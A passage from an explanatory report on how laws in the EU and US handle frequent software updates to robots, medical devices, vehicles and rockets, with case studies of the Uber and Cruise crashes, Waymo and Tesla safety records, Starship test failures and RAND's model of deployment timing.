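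The maker can choose between three kinds of assessment by a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry them out. The body can examine a design and approve it as a type, check a single machine, or approve and audit the maker's whole quality system. The last option probably suits frequent updates best, because it covers how the company designs and tests its machines, not just one version.

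The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A detector that learns while it works clearly qualifies, but many companies train a network, freeze it, sell it and replace it with a newly trained one a few months later, and it is unclear whether the term covers these. If it does not, a robot maker might be able to build a frozen network into its own machine without outside assessment. Makers of detectors sold separately have less room to avoid outside assessment, because the regulation lists devices that detect people in another category. Makers in that category can assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements.

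Until recently, a detector like this would also have faced the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU changed this in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because applying both the AI Act and machinery law could have produced overlapping obligations. The technical requirements for AI in machines will now come from machinery law, to which the European Commission must add requirements equivalent to those of the AI Act. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

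*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reprints the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over, including quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Machine makers will work without these additions for about 18 months after the machinery regulation takes effect, although EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the existing health and safety requirements apply in full during that time. In *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital rights group EDRi opposed the move to sector rules. Whether protection suffers depends largely on how the Commission writes these provisions.

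Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it during the first one, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains. This rule is in Article 43, which is not on the Commission's list, so machine makers may have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in their own regulation. Neither law specifies how precisely a company must describe a future change.

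### Approving a range of changes in advance

American medical device law is much more specific about this. A maker normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the maker to include a *predetermined change control plan* in an application instead. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's advice on such plans for AI is in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of guidance from December 2024.

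Imagine a surgical robot whose software finds the edge of a tumour and guides a cutting tool along it. The maker wants to retrain the software to find the edge more accurately and to raise the tool's top speed from 10 to 20 millimetres per second. According to the FDA's 2024 text, its plan should have three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each change, the reason for it, how often updates will happen, and whether all robots will receive the same version.
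- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the software, what results it must achieve, and how it will deliver the update and inform users.
- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control those risks.

The retraining fits this format well, because the FDA lists improving performance by retraining on new data as a suitable kind of change. The FDA wants the test data kept separate from the training data and generally taken from different sites, so the software can't pass by learning the quirks of one hospital's images.

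The higher speed is harder to approve in advance. If the robot takes a tenth of a second to recognise the edge and stop, the tool overshoots by 1 millimetre at the old speed and 2 millimetres at the new one. Tests on still images would show the software's improved accuracy but not the extra millimetre of cut tissue. The plan would need to name the new speed and include cutting tests at that speed, and the FDA might still refuse it. The agency's 2024 draft guidance on plans for all kinds of devices treated significant changes to design or specifications as unsuitable for such plans, according to JD Supra's *FDA promotes pre-approval for changes to devices, LDTs via PCCPs*.

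A maker cannot lower the pass mark if the retrained software fails a test. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that makers limit those updates. But the plan must keep the device within its intended use, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning.

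Another rule limits gradual drift between products. Many medical devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device had a change plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, each new product could build on the last one's changes without the FDA having reviewed the accumulated difference.

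*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The developers had to meet the statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity set for the original version. They also made sure no patient's data appeared in more than one dataset, and checked that the new version was no worse for particular groups of patients. A robot maker could similarly require each new version of a person detector to do at least as well as the last one at detecting workers who are crouching, wearing dark clothing or in dim light.

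Few companies use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had one. The study could not identify the barriers. One likely obstacle is that a maker has to know what it will change, and how to test the result, before applying. Fail-fast developers often learn this only after a failure. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, argues that without well-designed plans, reviews could delay useful improvements in robotic and AI-assisted surgery.

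Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker can update a device as fast as it can complete the agreed tests. Those tests can still miss a danger that neither the maker nor the FDA thought of.

### Updates to approved vehicles

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority approves a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from UNECE, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, extends this system to software updates. The authority assesses both the vehicle and the maker's process for managing updates. A certificate for the process lasts at most three years, according to a presentation by Intecs Solutions (2021), so the authority has to periodically reassess the process even if the vehicle has not changed.

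For each update, the maker works out whether the new software affects an existing approval. itemis' *UNECE R156* notes that this applies to updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent wirelessly. The maker also assigns an identification number to the approved software for a system such as the steering. An inspector can read this number from the vehicle to check its approval status, according to UL's *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156*. In 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* recorded a proposal to stop requiring makers to declare version changes at every update.

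Suppose a software update makes a driverless delivery van steer more smoothly and raises its top speed from 50 to 60 kilometres per hour. The maker first checks whether the update affects the van's steering approval. If it does, the maker asks the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one, perhaps after more tests. An update to the radio could go out immediately. Carmakers also need permission under national registration law to change approved systems on vehicles already on the road. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, called for countries to harmonise those laws.

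The higher speed matters more than the steering. If the van takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 23 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour and about 31 from 60. The faster van would still be moving at 36 kilometres per hour at the point where the slower one would have stopped. Good software records would show which vans had the new version, but engineers would still have to check whether the vans' sensors detect pedestrians far enough away to stop in time.

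New UN rules on automated driving should require the maker to address what happens to an approval when a vehicle changes after sale. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 in two versions, because countries belong to two agreements. GlobalAutoRegs identifies one version as UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicle types. According to the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of being notified. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the effective date.

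The other version is a global technical regulation under an agreement whose members include countries with different approval systems, such as the United States. It takes effect only through each country's own lawmaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked for comments on the draft, including how it might relate to future American rules.

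According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, the global version requires makers to have a safety management system, a safety case, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that they must monitor vehicles in service, report on their performance and fit a data recorder. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said both texts rely more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This gives developers more freedom to change their software, but an assessor must then judge whether the safety case still holds after each significant update.

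In May 2026, the drafters listed "system updates and thresholds" among the subjects for further work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For now, makers can release minor updates as quickly as any software company, while changes to approved systems have to wait for the authority. This depends on the maker recognising which updates matter. A company that wrongly classes the van's higher speed as minor could release the change without the authority ever seeing it.

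### Selling first and recalling later

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which specify how equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags must perform. They don't need to wait for NHTSA's approval, though the agency can buy vehicles and test them afterwards. Under federal law, the van's maker could send out the faster software the same day if the van still met the standards. Some states, however, require separate permits for driverless vehicles.

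The main federal control comes after sale. If the maker decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicle for free. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. The repair may be a software update, so a recalled van might be fixed without leaving its depot. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems.

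A wireless repair takes little time, but recognising the problem can take much longer. Suppose 1,000 vans each drive 100 miles a day and have one serious crash per million miles, and a software update doubles that rate. In the first month, the fleet would have about six serious crashes instead of three. Six or more would happen by chance in about one month in twelve even without the update, so the total alone would be weak evidence that the update was at fault. After three months, there would be about 18 crashes instead of nine, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. By then, the update would have caused about nine extra crashes. Investigators might find the cause sooner from a single crash, but only if the van had recorded what its software did.

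This system lets developers move fastest, but it also depends most on honest, prompt reporting. It covers robots less completely than cars. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a dangerous home humanoid, and the maker must report a potentially serious defect within 24 hours of learning of it. For a warehouse arm, OSHA can cite the employer but cannot make the manufacturer recall the arm. The manufacturer may still fix the fault because it fears lawsuits and losing customers.

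### Getting evidence from robots in use

All these laws work better with a *staged release*, in which the maker installs an update on a small part of the fleet, checks the results, and gradually extends it to the rest.

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots that each work 16 hours a day, and a new version contains a fault that causes a dangerous failure once every 10,000 hours on average. If every robot gets the update and the company takes a week to notice the problem and withdraw it, there will be about 11 dangerous failures. If only ten robots get it for the first two weeks, they will run for a total of 2,240 hours, with about an 80 per cent chance of no dangerous failures. Extending the update to 100 robots for another two weeks adds 22,400 hours and gives about an 89 per cent chance of at least one dangerous failure during that stage.

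Staging the release therefore limits the harm from a bad update, but a first stage without incidents is weak evidence that the update is safe. The company also has to choose the first customers carefully, because results from ten arms in tidy warehouses with experienced staff are a poor guide to what will happen in a busy warehouse full of temporary workers.

In *shadow mode*, the new software runs on a working robot and receives its sensor data, but the old software still controls the robot. Engineers then compare the two versions' decisions. This suits a new person detector because both detectors can examine the same pictures. If 100 arms each record 100 approaches a day, the company can compare the detectors on 300,000 approaches in 30 days. If the new detector never misses anyone whom the old one found, the rule of three puts its rate of such misses below one in 100,000 approaches. But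 the comparison will not reveal a crouching worker whom both detectors miss.

Shadow mode is much less useful for testing the faster arm. The old software still moves the arm at 1 metre per second, so the company can't learn how workers would react to an arm moving twice as fast. Once the two versions choose different movements, images from the real arm also no longer match those the new version would have received. Shadow mode is even less useful for testing a walking robot's balance, because each correction depends on the posture that the previous one produced. For these changes, a company has to rely on simulation, fenced tests and a slow release.

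Incident reports can reveal problems that the robot did not record, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how much the robots worked. If one company files twenty reports and another files five, the first could have robots that are more dangerous, a larger fleet, or staff who are more willing to report. To tell whether an update caused a problem, investigators need to know which software version was running during each incident, how many hours each version has run, and how often people came near the robots.

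### Letting trials change the rules

Evidence from trials can also show that the rules themselves are wrong. LIAISON, an EU-funded project led by Eduard Fosch-Villaronga at Leiden University, explored how robot developers could pass on what they learn to the people who write standards and laws. It grew out of COVR, a European project whose tools helped developers find the safety standards and test procedures relevant to their robots. LIAISON was based on the idea that developers who use these tools also discover where a standard is unclear, outdated or fails to cover a hazard. If someone collects those findings, rule-makers can revise the standard, and developers can then test their robots against the new version.

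For example, the separation distance for the warehouse arm was based on people walking at 1.6 metres per second. If pilots in several warehouses showed that workers often hurry down the aisle at 2.5 metres per second near the end of a shift, the original arm would need 1.45 metres instead of 1.09. A company could correct its own robots within days. If it shared the measurements, a standards committee could correct the assumption for everyone, including companies that had never run a pilot. Trials might also show that a requirement is stricter than necessary.

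Such a process would need safeguards against selective reporting, because companies have an incentive to publish successful trials and withhold embarrassing ones. Rule-makers could require participants to register each trial beforehand and report every result, including those from robots they later abandoned. Rule-makers would also need to hear from the workers in each trial. Even then, the process would be slow compared with robotics development. The planned standard for balancing robots has a three-year timetable, during which a developer that updates its software every two weeks would release 78 versions.

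## What happened when companies tested hazardous machines in public?

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi dragged another along a street in 2023, and debris from SpaceX's Starship fell across Caribbean air routes in 2025. Waymo's cars, by contrast, have driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver, with far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. All four companies changed their machines often, so frequent change alone doesn't explain why some tests went badly. Thin staffing, disabled safeguards and slow disclosure explain much more. Cars and rockets differ from warehouse arms, but companies have tested them in public for much longer than they have tested humanoids.

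### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing self-driving software in a modified Volvo in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried no passengers, but the test exposed everyone else on the road to risk. It was following an 11.2-mile (18 km) loop that Uber's test cars had already driven about 50,000 times.

The main safeguard was an operator in the driver's seat, who had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car. It then gave the second person's note-taking to the operator, with a tablet to make it easier. Uber said this let it run more test cars. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the test software controlled the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

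A car with an automated driving system still in development hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

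| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | Software's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still, or driving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
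| 1.2 | Bicycle | Entering the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently |

The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object. The woman's classification kept changing, so the software never calculated that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although its operators routinely encountered them and trained for them.

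If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited one second so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could step in, but it gave the operator no warning during that second. It then braked hard only if that would prevent the collision completely. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her.

Removing the one-second wait would have helped only partly, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the wait, let the software brake to reduce the impact of an unavoidable collision, and quadrupled the build-up limit. With the new limit, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 mph.

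The safeguard that Uber had disabled might have saved the woman. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements, and its standard braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. Uber resolved the technical conflict between the two systems by changing its radars' frequency, and resumed testing nine months after the crash with both systems active.

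The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors.

The NTSB also says that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. This is a problem for a company that relies on a human supervisor while it improves its software, because each improvement gives the supervisor less reason to pay attention. Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job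 was to assess the risks of road testing.

Uber had little warning from its earlier record. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving cars, another vehicle had hit the test car. The 50,000 loops amounted to about 560,000 miles, or 0.2% of the 275 million in RAND's calculation, so Uber could infer almost nothing from a clean record on that route about the risk of killing someone.

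### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

By October 2023, Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, was carrying passengers in San Francisco in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. This put pedestrians and other road users at risk as well as the passengers. The safeguards were the car's own ability to detect hazards, a remote assistance team, and an automatic manoeuvre that moved the car out of traffic after some kinds of collision.

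On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Engineers at the consulting firm Exponent found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. According to Cruise, which published the findings, this made the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a safe state, in the sense used for the warehouse arm, but with a person underneath, the car was only safe if it stayed where it was.

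*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by operating the car more cautiously. It could have made the car wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, or kept a safety driver on board while still developing the software. Neither measure required better detection, though either would have taken time or money.

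Cruise handled the aftermath badly. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team had to work it out on its own early the next morning. More than 100 employees knew before Cruise met regulators that day. The company planned to show regulators a video of what had happened rather than describe it, but connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

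Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports due one day and ten days after the crash, and first described it in a report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. By then, California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company paid a $1.5 million civil penalty over the reports. It also recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported.

Accounts of Cruise's intentions differ. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Smith (2024) noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covered almost none of their dealings with each other. Ten months after the firm's report, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal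 Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. It agreed to pay another $500,000. The admission is hard to reconcile with the firm's account.

In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the time and resources the business would need, so the accident was probably not the only reason.

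### What road-test permits did

Arizona let Uber test without applying for permission. The state's 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct its movement if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing empty cars to submit a written statement within 60 days of starting. Tests with an operator on board were exempt from this requirement, and Arizona had no process for checking the statements it received.

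The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review the application before granting a testing permit. Writing such a plan would probably have made Uber notice that nobody was checking its operators. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to make developers' voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them.

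California was stricter, issuing separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deploying cars commercially. Cruise had the permits it needed, but the review did not reveal that its cars might keep driving with a person underneath.

Both states could stop a company quickly after an accident. Arizona suspended Uber's testing after eight days, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after 22. The main advantage of a permit is therefore the review beforehand, but two accidents are little evidence of how many others such reviews have prevented.

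### Waymo's expansion

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, also runs driverless taxis. It tested with safety drivers first and then removed them area by area, beginning near Phoenix. Remote staff can send guidance to a car that gets stuck. Waymo (2023) reports that by early 2023 its cars had driven their first million miles without a driver, with two collisions serious enough for a police report.

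By March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million such miles: 80.6 million in Phoenix, 67.1 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 51.8 million in Los Angeles, 15.8 million in Austin and 5.4 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a reduction of 94 per cent. These figures imply that Waymo had about three such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 50.

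Three is a small number, so chance could have shifted the result somewhat. If the human benchmark is accurate, the true reduction probably lies between 82 and 99 per cent. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as also reporting 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 82 per cent fewer with any reported injury. All three comparisons count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

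These are the company's own figures, but *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, supports the general conclusion. The choice of benchmark still matters, because human drivers don't report every minor crash and driving conditions differ between roads. Waymo (2025) says it updates its methods as well as its data, so part of any change between releases may come from the method.

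The record is much weaker for particular places and software versions. At the benchmark's average rate, human drivers would have had only about one serious-injury crash over the distance Waymo drove in Atlanta, so Waymo's results there are weak evidence on their own. The 220 million miles also combine many versions of the software. By the end of 2025, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week. Human drivers would have about two serious-injury crashes in two weeks at that pace, so even with a fleet this large, it takes months to establish that a new version is safer than people. The total mileage is better evidence that Waymo's way of testing and releasing updates works than that any one update is safe.

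The miles driven are also too few to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused between two and three deaths over the same distance. Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

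### Tesla's supervised cars and robotaxis

Tesla tests more widely, because its customers do much of the test driving. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary roads while the owner watches and remains responsible. The main safeguard is the owner's attention, which a cabin camera monitors. Other road users are also exposed to the risk. In June 2025, Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin, at first with an employee on board.

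The weakness of human supervision was already known. The NTSB had named driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, both involving Teslas using an earlier driver-assistance system.

In November 2025, Tesla reported roughly one major collision per 5 million miles driven with its supervised software in North America, compared with one per 700,000 miles for American drivers overall. Those rates equal about 20 and 143 major collisions per 100 million miles. Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or similar restraint deploys, so its figures look comparable with Waymo's.

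| | Waymo's driverless taxis | Tesla's supervised software |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 220.6 million miles by March 2026 | More than 6 billion miles by November 2025 |
| Who drives | The software | The software, with an owner ready to take over |
| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same areas | American drivers in general |
| Reduction in airbag crashes | 82 per cent | About 86 per cent |

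Tesla's figure measures how well the owner and the software drive together, while Waymo's measures driving without anyone at the wheel, so Tesla's slightly better figure doesn't show that its software is safer. If Tesla's software on its own would cause a major collision every 50,000 miles, and owners prevented 99 out of 100, Tesla would record one every 5 million miles, even though the software would be far more dangerous than a human driver if nobody supervised it.

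The comparison groups also differ. Tesla owners choose when to switch the software on, and may use it more often on easy roads. Their cars are newer than the average American car, and newer cars have better emergency braking whether or not the software is on. Waymo's benchmark at least comes from the areas where its cars operate.

Tesla's robotaxis would make a fairer comparison with Waymo's, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for Tesla's. IIHS explains that companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

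In a lawsuit filed in July 2026, Javier Medrano, who managed Tesla's testing in Houston, alleges "severe, systemic safety oversight defects" (Richman, 2026, *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*). He also alleges that understaffing forced overworked operators to run unsafe tests around the clock (Kenney, 2026, *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'*).

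The fullest account is IT之家's *被解雇的特斯拉FSD区域经理起诉前东家，直言Robotaxi是“移动的危险* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Engadget report. Medrano, a regional manager for Tesla's FSD who sued the company after it fired him, says his team of safety operators grew to 38, although a senior Autopilot manager had set a standard of 15 per manager. He had to review driving clips, ride along every week, handle incidents and stay on call for long hours. When he warned that he might not be able to sleep or eat normally, the senior manager allegedly replied that he didn't see how Medrano was busy.

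Medrano says an incident woke him one night and that he then gave an operator unsafe instructions. The operator stayed at a hazardous scene for an hour, and a person who seemed disoriented approached during that time. Medrano reported the staffing problem behind the incident and says Tesla fired him in retaliation. He wants his job back, lost pay, share awards and damages.

IT之家's account includes no reply from Tesla, and no court had tested the allegations when it was published. As with the Figure lawsuit, the details come from a dismissed employee. They cover October 2024 to May 2025, before the Austin service began, so they concern test drives more than paid rides. But Tesla's staffing records should show whether one person managed 38 operators. If one person did, Tesla repeated part of Uber's mistake, because a company that relies on human supervisors also needs enough people to oversee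 them.

IT之家 also cites a May 2026 Reuters report in which workers who label Tesla's camera footage said they often saw the software fail at basic driving. Their accounts are worrying, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because a company would have good reason to send its labellers the clips in which something went wrong.

### Starship and planned damage

SpaceX develops its giant rocket Starship by flying prototypes, many of which it expects to lose. The rocket has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage also called Starship, or simply the ship. The test flights carry no crew, but debris could hit people in aircraft, on boats and on islands along the route. The main safeguard is to keep people out of the areas where debris is likely to fall.

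The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, normally treats the unplanned loss of a rocket as a *mishap*. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* also lists the failure of a safety-critical system and hazardous debris landing outside the defined areas as mishaps. After a mishap, the operator usually has to investigate and cannot fly again until the FAA is satisfied that the public will be safe.

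A company that destroys prototypes on purpose would spend much of its time grounded under that rule. The FAA (2020) therefore included an exception for *test-induced damage* when it rewrote its launch regulations. Before the flight, the operator tells the FAA what it wants to test, what might break and what the risks are. Damage within what they agreed does not count as a mishap, provided that nobody dies or is seriously injured, nobody else's property is damaged, and no hazardous debris leaves the cleared area. The Code of Federal Regulations lists these conditions under *Test-induced damage*.

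For Starship's fourth flight, in 2024, the FAA accepted three possible causes of losing the ship: a failed heat shield, flaps that could not control its descent, and an engine failure during the landing burn. According to Flying, the agency added new exceptions for the seventh flight. The FAA approved these possible failures in advance, much as medical device law lets a maker get future changes approved in advance.

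SpaceX lost both stages of Starship on its ninth flight, in May 2025, but had to investigate only the loss of the ship. The FAA decided that an approved exception covered the loss of the booster, as *FAA requires SpaceX to investigate Starship Flight 9 mishap* reports. No exception covered the ship's failure to complete its flight as planned.

This may be the clearest legal version of "fail fast" for a hazardous machine. It distinguishes failing at the task from failing to protect people, and requires the company to state beforehand which failures it expects. But it works only if the debris stays within the area the FAA has cleared of people.

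On its seventh Starship flight, on 16 January 2025, SpaceX flew a new version of the ship that was 2 metres taller and had a redesigned fuel feed system (Via Satellite, 2025). The ship broke up during the ascent, and debris fell over the Turks and Caicos Islands. The FAA looked into reports of property damage there (Zafar, *FAA Confirms SpaceX Starship Flight 7 Mishap Investigation*). SpaceX said that development testing is unpredictable by definition.

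The FAA closes some airspace before a launch and holds a larger *debris response area* in reserve. It activates this area only if the rocket fails in a way that could drop debris outside the closed zone, and aircraft must then leave or stay out. This keeps more airspace open during a normal launch but depends on fast communication. In Astronomy's *FAA grounds SpaceX Starship after V3 debut*, Steve Jangelis of the Air Line Pilots Association complains that on four test flights that needed the larger area, the FAA activated it within the required six and a half minutes only once, partly because SpaceX was slow to respond.

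An airliner cruising at 850 kilometres per hour covers about 92 kilometres in six and a half minutes, so it could fly into danger even if a warning arrives on time. Astronomy also cites a Wall Street Journal report that SpaceX did not immediately tell the FAA about the January failure, and that air traffic controllers learned of it from pilots who saw falling debris. A fence around a warehouse robot arm protects people without relying on a timely warning.

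The FAA then enlarged the areas it closes before launch. On the ninth flight, all the debris landed inside them, according to an FAA statement quoted by Inside Outer Space. That is one success, but larger closures disrupt more air traffic. The FAA also warned pilots to consider carrying extra fuel in case they had to wait for the airspace to reopen.

### How much was due to speed?

Starship provides the best evidence that, under rapid redesign, a good record with one version may not carry over to the next. After a run of successful tests in 2024, SpaceX had to investigate mishaps on the first three flights of a new version. When it introduced a third version in May 2026, the FAA required another investigation, although nobody was hurt. SpaceX accepts this risk because each flight reveals faults that ground tests miss.

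The road accidents provide less evidence about the effects of development speed. Neither the NTSB's findings nor the causes that Exponent identified at Cruise include a particular software update. Both companies used rapid iteration to fix the faults, and Cruise had new software ready about a month after its crash, but they found the faults through crashes that injured people.

Poor staffing and oversight were more directly to blame in Tempe. Uber could have kept the second operator and watched its own recordings without slowing its programmers. At Cruise, disclosure mattered more, because the dragging lasted only seconds but the company left it out of its written reports for a month. SpaceX was similarly slow to warn air traffic control.

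However, speed and management are partly linked, because a company in a hurry may treat a safeguard as an obstacle even if its engineers could work just as quickly with it in place. Uber removed the second operator so that it could run more cars, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* criticises Cruise for giving priority to driverless operation. Waymo shows that a company can update its software regularly and still keep serious crashes rare, but it also had a wealthy parent company and years of supervised driving behind it.

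### What five cases cannot prove

These cases are not a random sample. Uber and Cruise are well documented because someone was badly hurt and investigators could demand records. Other companies may have used a single distracted operator for years without hitting anyone, and nobody would have written a report about it. The cases can show how a particular accident happened, but not how often such practices lead to one.

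These cases also can't show what would have happened if a company had worked more slowly. Uber might have kept two operators in the car and still hit the woman, or it might have tested half as often and encountered her when the operator was paying attention. The results don't transfer directly to robots either. A car can usually stop safely within seconds, and a biped may not be able to, but it is easier to keep people away from a robot in a warehouse than from a car on a city street.

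To find out whether faster iteration causes more accidents, researchers would need every company's mileage, software updates and serious incidents, including those that never made the news. NHTSA's consent order required similar data from Cruise, in regular reports on mileage, material software updates and safety measures. But the order applied only to Cruise, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis less than three months later.

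## Would waiting for proof cost more lives than it saves?

Waiting until driverless cars are nearly perfect could allow hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths, provided that early cars are safer than human drivers and keep improving. The argument for deploying early is much weaker for warehouse and home robots, because most of them would replace work that rarely kills anyone.

### The RAND model

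More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. That year Mark Rosekind, head of the road safety regulator NHTSA, asked how many lives the country would lose if it waited for perfect self-driving cars. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote RAND's report on test miles, built a model with David Groves to estimate that number.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that compares yearly road deaths with and without automated cars. The user chooses, and the model does not predict, how quickly the cars spread, how safe they are at release and later, how much people travel, how much ordinary cars improve, and whether cars already sold can receive upgrades.

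RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the hundreds of futures RAND examined. In the first, autonomous cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. They are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of miles driven after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers trust these cars sooner, so they reach 80 per cent of miles driven in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

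Kalra and Groves also compared releasing autonomous vehicles when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017), the 10 per cent policy saved more lives under nearly all conditions in the short term and under all conditions in the long term.

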